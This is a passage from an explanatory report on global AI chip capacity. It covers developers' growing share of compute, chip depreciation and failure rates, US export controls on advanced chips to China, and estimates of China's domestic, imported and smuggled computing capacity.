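The Amazon site, the largest, had 470,000 H100e, only about 3 per cent of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's more than fivefold, while the total capacity ever sold tripled. A developer can outgrow the total by taking a larger share of new chips or by taking over chips that someone else was using. Anthropic took over existing chips in 2026, when it rented all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) from SpaceXAI, a deal that added nothing to the world's stock.

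A share cannot rise above 100 per cent, so this kind of growth has to end. If a group of developers starts with a share s and grows by a factor a each year, while the world grows by a factor b, then:

share after t years = s × (a ÷ b)^t

In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share rises by a third annually. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. The result is sensitive to both growth rates.

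| Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 | 8.8 |

The middle row combines Epoch AI's rate for the developers with the slower growth in sales since 2024. If all five developers grew a third faster than the world, their share would rise from 38 per cent to 100 per cent in a little over three years. In practice it would stop rising before reaching 100 per cent, because other companies hold long contracts and have profitable uses for their chips. Google and Meta, for example, are unlikely to give up the chips they use to choose advertisements.

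Spending in 2026 suggests that the share held by the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, is still rising. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and has promised to spend $542 billion to $567 billion in the coming years, including up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Its internal forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 implies that its power capacity will grow more slowly than before. If the number is 12, growth would be 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold.

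Once the leaders use most of the stock, they can grow only as fast as it does. For them to grow fourfold a year, the whole industry would then have to add four times as much capacity each year as the year before. With price-performance improving by 30 per cent a year, capex would have to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise the leaders' growth will slow, probably before the end of the decade.

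### Failure

A chip's value in its owner's accounts falls on a schedule that has no effect on whether the chip still works.

Meta's Llama 3 paper reports that unexpected problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about once every three hours. Meta traced 148 of these to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a different chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3 per cent of its chips in 54 days, equivalent to 9 per cent a year.

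The real rate of loss was probably lower, because a restart or a repair fixes many faults. It could also change as chips age, and 54 days is too short to show this. With a loss rate of 9 per cent a year, 62 per cent of chips would survive for five years, compared with 86 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent.

### The dispute over useful life

Companies choose the useful life over which they spread the cost of a server, and a longer life makes current profits look better. Servers that cost $90 billion reduce annual profit by $15 billion if the owner assumes a six-year life, and by $30 billion if it assumes three years.

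If servers turn out to last three years, depreciating them over six overstates profit at first and understates it later, when the company is still deducting the cost of servers it no longer uses. A company that buys more servers every year has more new ones than old ones, so its total profit stays overstated until its purchases slow.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of depreciating their computing equipment over too many years. He argued that Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years made such long lives implausible, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That year Amazon had shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta had lengthened its own to five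 and a half.

Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were at 100 per cent utilisation. This shows that chips can work for that long and that Google still has uses for them. But he was presumably counting the hours the chips were in use, and a chip in constant use may still earn much less than it did when new. Google also pays little for TPUs and controls the software that runs on them, so its experience may not apply to a company that rents out Nvidia chips.

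Rents are a better measure of economic value. Epoch AI cites one-year H100 rents of around $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, and a survey from August 2025 that put long contracts at $1.30. Longer contracts have lower hourly rates, which explains part of the drop, but H100s clearly lost value. They were still well worth running, because an H100 and its cooling draw about 2 kilowatts, which costs 20 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Once an owner has paid for the chip, it makes sense to keep it running as long as the rent covers electricity and maintenance.

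The calculation changes if a site has no spare power, because old chips then use power that new ones could use. A megawatt can run either 688 H100s, which would earn about $890 an hour at the August 2025 rent, or 478 Blackwell chips in GB200 systems, which would earn about $1,580 an hour at $3.30 per chip. Replacing the H100s would bring in an extra $6 million a year. The new systems would cost about $22 million, at roughly $46,500 per chip including the server, so they would take almost four years to pay for themselves even if rents stayed the same. An owner who could find another megawatt would do better to run both.

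Older chips are easier to justify replacing. A megawatt of A100s, the generation before the H100, provides only about 350 H100e, compared with 1,200 for a megawatt of Blackwells.

Evidence since Burry's accusation mostly suggests that chips stay useful for longer than two to three years. The first H100s were already more than three years old when rents rose in early 2026, although a shortage caused that increase. If supply overtakes demand in 2028, rents could fall quickly, and six years may then look too long for chips bought at 2026 prices. Four or five years seems a reasonable central assumption for the useful life of Nvidia chips, but the actual figure could be much lower or higher.

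### How much retirement takes from the stock

Epoch AI assumes that a typical chip lasts between three and six years. How much this matters depends on how fast the stock is growing. If the number of chips made each year grows by a factor g, the total ever made eventually grows by the same factor. The total was therefore smaller by a factor of g^L exactly L years ago. If every chip lasts L years, all the chips in that earlier total have since retired, so:

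retired share of all chips ever made = g^−L

| Yearly growth in additions | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 4 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1.7 times | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| 1.3 times | 46% | 35% | 21% |

At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, retiring chips after three years would remove only 6 per cent of the stock. The real share is smaller because sales grew faster than this before 2025. Chips sold by the end of 2023 make up only about 3 per cent of the likely total at the end of 2026. The dispute over useful life therefore has very little effect on current estimates of the stock, although it matters a great deal for profits.

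Random failures have little effect on this. If a fraction d of the stock fails each year, the stock is smaller than the total ever made by a fraction of roughly d ÷ (g − 1 + d). Failures of 9 per cent a year would reduce the stock by 6 per cent at g = 2.5 and by 23 per cent at g = 1.3.

The formula g^−L also gives the share of each year's new chips that only replaces old ones, because the chips retiring this year are those that makers sold L years ago. With four-year lives, replacement takes 3 per cent of new chips at g = 2.5 and 35 per cent at g = 1.3. If additions stayed at 30 million H100e a year, replacement would eventually take all of them, and the stock would level off at 120 million H100e.

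## Export controls: what the rules restrict

The United States requires a licence to send advanced chips to China. Since 19 November 2026, it has also required one for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing capacity to Chinese companies. The US government will consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. But China restricts imports of the H200, and Nvidia has stopped shipping it there.

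### When an exporter needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues licences under the Export Administration Regulations, each permitting a particular transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the chip's performance, destination, user and intended use. An H100 bound for Shanghai needs a licence because of its performance and destination. A slower chip also needs one if the exporter knows that it will go into certain supercomputers in China. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

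BIS also sets a policy for judging licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review it has no default answer. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing this policy, without changing the list of chips that need a licence.

Many AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and another company may put them into servers elsewhere in Asia. US law covers these chips through "foreign direct product" rules, which apply to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or equipment. The rule for AI chips is section 734.9(h) of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security last rewrote in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025. TSMC's factories use American equipment and its customers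 use American design software, so section 734.9(h) can apply to almost any advanced chip.

### Total processing performance

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The peak is the dense figure, without the shortcut that skips zeros. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

An H100's TPP is almost the same at 16 bits as at 8 bits. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the rules use the highest value. Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,832 therefore usually gives its capacity in H100e.

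Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. Measuring density prevents designers from avoiding a TPP limit by making smaller chips. A designer could divide an H100 into four chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, and a customer could buy four times as many. Each chip would fall below a TPP limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4.

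### From the A100 to the H20

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export to China any chip that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the full arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. Chips now needed a licence if their TPP was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and their performance density was at least 5.92. A lower band of restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 3.2.

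| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

For about a year, Chinese companies could legally add one H100e with every H800 they bought. After October 2023, the best Nvidia chip they could buy without a licence was the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just below the new limits. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so a million would add 150,000 H100e to China's stock.

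That figure understates the H20's usefulness for inference, because its memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. TPP doesn't account for memory, which left a gap in the rules.

### Memory and chipmaking tools

China can also add to its stock by making its own chips, so the US restricts what Chinese chipmakers need. The October 2022 rule covered equipment for producing advanced processors and memory, and limited the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese factories. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from a processor.

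The limit on HBM bandwidth is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory stack, which every HBM product made at the time exceeded. HBM already packaged with a processor does not need a separate licence, because the rules for the finished chip apply instead. Nvidia could therefore still sell H20s, each with 96 gigabytes of HBM, while Huawei lost its legal supply of foreign HBM for its own chips.

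### A worldwide system that never started

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with generous exceptions for close allies. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832). The rule would also have controlled the unpublished weights, or parameters, of the most advanced models.

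Companies had 120 days after the rule's publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas never limited any country's stock. BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

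### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which TPP measures. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use.

The administration said in July that it would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so the policy change added very little to China's stock of computing capacity.

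### The H200 and its conditions

In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832, 6.7 times that of the H20, and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. A Blackwell chip has a TPP of nearly 40,000, far over the limit.

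According to the rule text in the Federal Register (2026), an applicant has to certify that:

- the product was already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received of that product;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States;
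- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

If American customers have received 1 million H200s, for example, China can receive at most 500,000. The cap stops rising once American customers switch to newer chips.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries or to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s at a data centre in Shenzhen than at one in Kuala Lumpur.

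TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States before Nvidia can export them to China. The US government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). The tariff is $6,400 on a chip worth $25,600, the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025. The government probably collects the money on import because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

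### Beijing's limits and Nvidia's halt

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. According to AsiaOne, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Those 600,000 chips would provide as much capacity as the upper end of Epoch AI's range for all of Huawei's 2025 sales.

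Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At $25,600 each, that would be about 94,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost more than $15 billion. The gap could exist because Nvidia recorded other sales in earlier quarters, because it still owns many of the chips in Hong Kong, or because the 600,000 figure is too high.

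On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The American licensing policy remains in place, so sales could resume if Beijing and Nvidia both wanted them to.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy H100s legally and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

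The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips rather than the cloud service, which it still does not treat as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

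A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

About 300 Blackwell chips, or just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, also reach the limit. At 30 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than a hundredth of what 100,000 H100s could do. That is far too little computing to train a leading model quickly, but enough to serve a fair number of users or run many experiments.

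Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between connected sites. According to Morrison Foerster, the total covers "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at one site and 400 at another. Each site is below the limit, but if the two are linked, their 900 chips total 14.2 million TPP (900 × 15,832), and the operator needs a licence.

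A change of use can also trigger the licence requirement. If a Japanese operator bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent them all to a Chinese company, it needs a licence, even though the chips do not move. This applies even if the operator got the chips from someone other than the original buyer. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

Data centres that already provided this much capacity to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports. The rule took effect on publication, but the public can comment until 19 January, and BIS could still revise it.

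Commercial recommender systems are exempt, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot.

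The rule also requires factories that make chips for outside designers to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption for designers in countries subject to licence requirements, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

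### Congress in December

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

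*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment to China, give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching controls, and require American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

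Scott gave his support on the day his committee questioned Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export rules. Huang had resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. At the hearing he acknowledged that people smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks, the main sponsor of the Overwatch bill, said the hearing showed the need to act now, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). On 9 December The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) described the bills as moving quickly, but they were not yet law.

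An immediate ban on Blackwell sales would change little, because BIS already presumes it will deny license applications for them. The ban would mainly stop the administration from relaxing that policy the way it relaxed the policy for the H200.

### Arguments over the design

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the controls are meant to stop Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to train and run models that could help with weapons, cyber-attacks and espionage. The H200 policy also aims to preserve America's technological lead while allowing some sales. These aims partly conflict, since every H200 sold to China can be used to train models there.

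Many in Congress therefore consider the controls too weak. Senate Democrats pressed President Trump on them when he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The 50 per cent cap would still allow hundreds of thousands of H200 chips, each 6.7 times as powerful as an H20 by the government's own measure, though the administration can reply that the H200 is a generation old and that the conditions put American buyers first. Diplomacy also affects enforcement. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

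Others object that controls hurt American chipmakers. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) uses this argument to oppose adding chip measures to the defence bill. Lost sales also leave more of the Chinese market to Huawei. But the immediate cost looks small. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China was about 2 per cent of its revenue that quarter, and while AI chips are scarce it can sell most of its output elsewhere. Even if Washington lifted every restriction, Beijing's import limits would still protect Huawei. The long-term cost could be larger if Chinese developers permanently stop writing software for Nvidia chips.

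China's government objects that the curbs threaten global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This concern is most plausible for the MATCH Act, which would affect foreign companies with large Chinese sales, such as ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Fixed performance limits also let designers make chips that fall just below them, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20. BIS could use vaguer criteria, but exporters would then struggle to know which chips need a licence. The April 2025 restriction and the H200 rule both accounted for memory bandwidth, which makes the limits harder to design around. But Nvidia had sold many chips before each correction, and those chips remain in China's stock.

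The remote-access rule also has gaps. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. The exemption for recommender systems is hard to police because the same chips can run a language model. BIS's summary of the rule refers to overseas data centres, so renting chips inside the United States appears to remain legal. Still, splitting work between distant, unconnected sites would make training a large model much harder, and operators have to investigate who owns their customers. The rule will therefore probably restrict large training runs more than inference, which a company can easily divide between sites.

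Lawyers and policy experts have also questioned how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS will have to interpret and enforce text it did not write, though this does not make the rule invalid. Morrison Foerster raises the more practical problem that the rule makes "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Operators that relied on BIS's 2009 position could therefore face questions about contracts they signed years ago.

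## China's computing capacity under the controls

China had AI chips equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world total. Chinese companies rented the equivalent of perhaps another million abroad. Chinese-made chips supplied the largest share of the capacity inside the country, smuggled chips about a third, and legal imports the rest. Estimates of smuggling and renting are very uncertain, which makes it hard to tell how much the controls have achieved.

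### Where the world's chips end up

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production. In outline, such a count works like this:

capacity added in a country = imports − re-exports + domestic production

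Customs records mostly give the value of servers, so analysts have to estimate the number of chips from it. The same customs codes cover ordinary servers, and a high average price per unit is the main sign that a shipment contains AI chips. A smuggled server can also be counted in the wrong country if, for example, Malaysia records its arrival but not its departure. Chips are counted by location, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts as Malaysian.

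By these shares, the United States has about 14.8 million of the 20.5 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and China has about 2 million. Adding up China's sources separately gives almost the same total for China.

| Source, to the end of 2025 | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
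| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Total in China | 2.0 million | |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total available | 3.05 million | |

The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI. The others come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk's own total is lower, at 2.8 million H100e (with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million), because it assumes less smuggling.

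Legal imports are the best-known part of China's computing capacity because the sellers are public companies. Before October 2022, China bought about 198,000 A100s, equal to 62,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). In the following year it bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, adding 155,000 H100e. The 1.5 million H20s it bought after that added only 224,000 H100e. Legal imports have since nearly stopped. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US allowed their sale.

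### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

A smuggled chip has to leave its declared buyer and then reach a user in China, usually through a reseller. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) models each stage separately and combines the results.

The diversion model starts with allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up nine-tenths of that capacity. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equal to about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000, because Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips the company had bought. The model then corrects for false allegations and undetected cases:

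smuggled capacity = alleged capacity × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that the reports are about 80 per cent accurate and also allows for doubts specific to each case. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and possibly none of the missing Megaspeed chips. Its median detection rate is 25 per cent, based partly on the rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60.

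The median result is 530,000 H100e, which at a detection rate of 25 per cent implies that roughly 130,000 H100e of the chips that reached China were detected. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million if the detection rate were 10 per cent, or about 160,000 if it were 80 per cent. The detection rate therefore matters more than the details of any one case, and the analogy with tax evasion is weak support for the rate used.

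The resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, mostly selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. If 75 vendors sold 1,600 chips each, they would sell 120,000 in total. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling. Epoch AI's median assumption is that resellers handle 82 per cent of the trade, which would bring the total to about 146,000 chips. The full Monte Carlo simulation also allows for larger vendors during the H20 ban of 2025 and converts chips to H100e. Its median is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

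Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion results, and gets a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because a very high result from one model is usually averaged with an ordinary one from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two models' errors are largely independent. Both models draw partly on the same journalism, so the true uncertainty may be wider.

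Evidence since April is mixed. Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, which would remove the second-largest case, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Grunewald cites reports that a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about half of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate, though it is unclear how much the cases overlap.

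### Other estimates of smuggling

The first widely used estimate, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025.

| Smuggled capacity (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
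| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's comparison converts the chips in CNAS's estimate to only 103,000 H100e because about a third of them were older A100s, whereas ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share, and this difference explains much of the remaining gap.

The three estimates share some inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's assumptions about vendors. New cases can also change the results a lot. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

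Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese importers have less reason to hide the trade, since selling these chips is not illegal in China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to capacity, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e. Malaysia is only one route. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) also traces purchases by Chinese universities.

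SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher estimate, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At Epoch AI's power figures for each chip, that would run about 1 million H100s, or enough Blackwells to equal 1.8 million H100s. The total includes most of 2026, so it may not contradict Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 for the end of 2025.

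SemiAnalysis publishes some customs data but keeps much of its evidence for paying subscribers. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of this mismatch arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The average value of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia is stronger evidence, because $350,000 to $450,000 is far too high for ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. If all of it were AI servers at the Supermicro ratio, it would amount to about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for the previous two years combined.

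### Chips made in China

Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that Chinese companies had produced. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came second with about 70,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that, at least on paper, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing capacity in China, partly because legal Nvidia sales had paused.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would amount to about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The total capacity of Huawei's output would rise to about 1.7 times its 2025 level, growing more slowly than the number of chips because the new Ascend 950 is rated at only half an H100, compared with about three-quarters for the older 910C.

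Huawei designed the 950 around the limits of its manufacturer, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls deny SMIC the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which costs more and leaves more room for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin.

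Defects also make large dies expensive. If they fall at random, the share of good dies is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a phone chip work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei's 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 950 uses two of about 400. At that defect rate, switching to the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many good dies per wafer. SMIC's actual defect rate may be quite different, but the calculation shows why Huawei accepted a weaker chip.

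Huawei also avoided SMIC's limits for a time by using dies from TSMC. It bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, and a teardown of the 910C showed TSMC dies inside.

SMIC can probably make enough dies without them, but memory is a tighter limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, and that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

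### The memory shortage

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before the United States restricted its sale. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei, which would be about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes a stack. Huawei used about 122 million gigabytes to make 300,000 of its 910B chips, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 of its 910Cs, with 128 each, allowing for a packaging yield of 80 per cent. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use all of this memory in 2026.

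The table shows where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from. The capacities are calculated from each chip's rating and add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total because of rounding.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese low-power DRAM, not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 330,000 |
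| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about 14 per cent of this capacity. The estimate of smuggled memory is speculative because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

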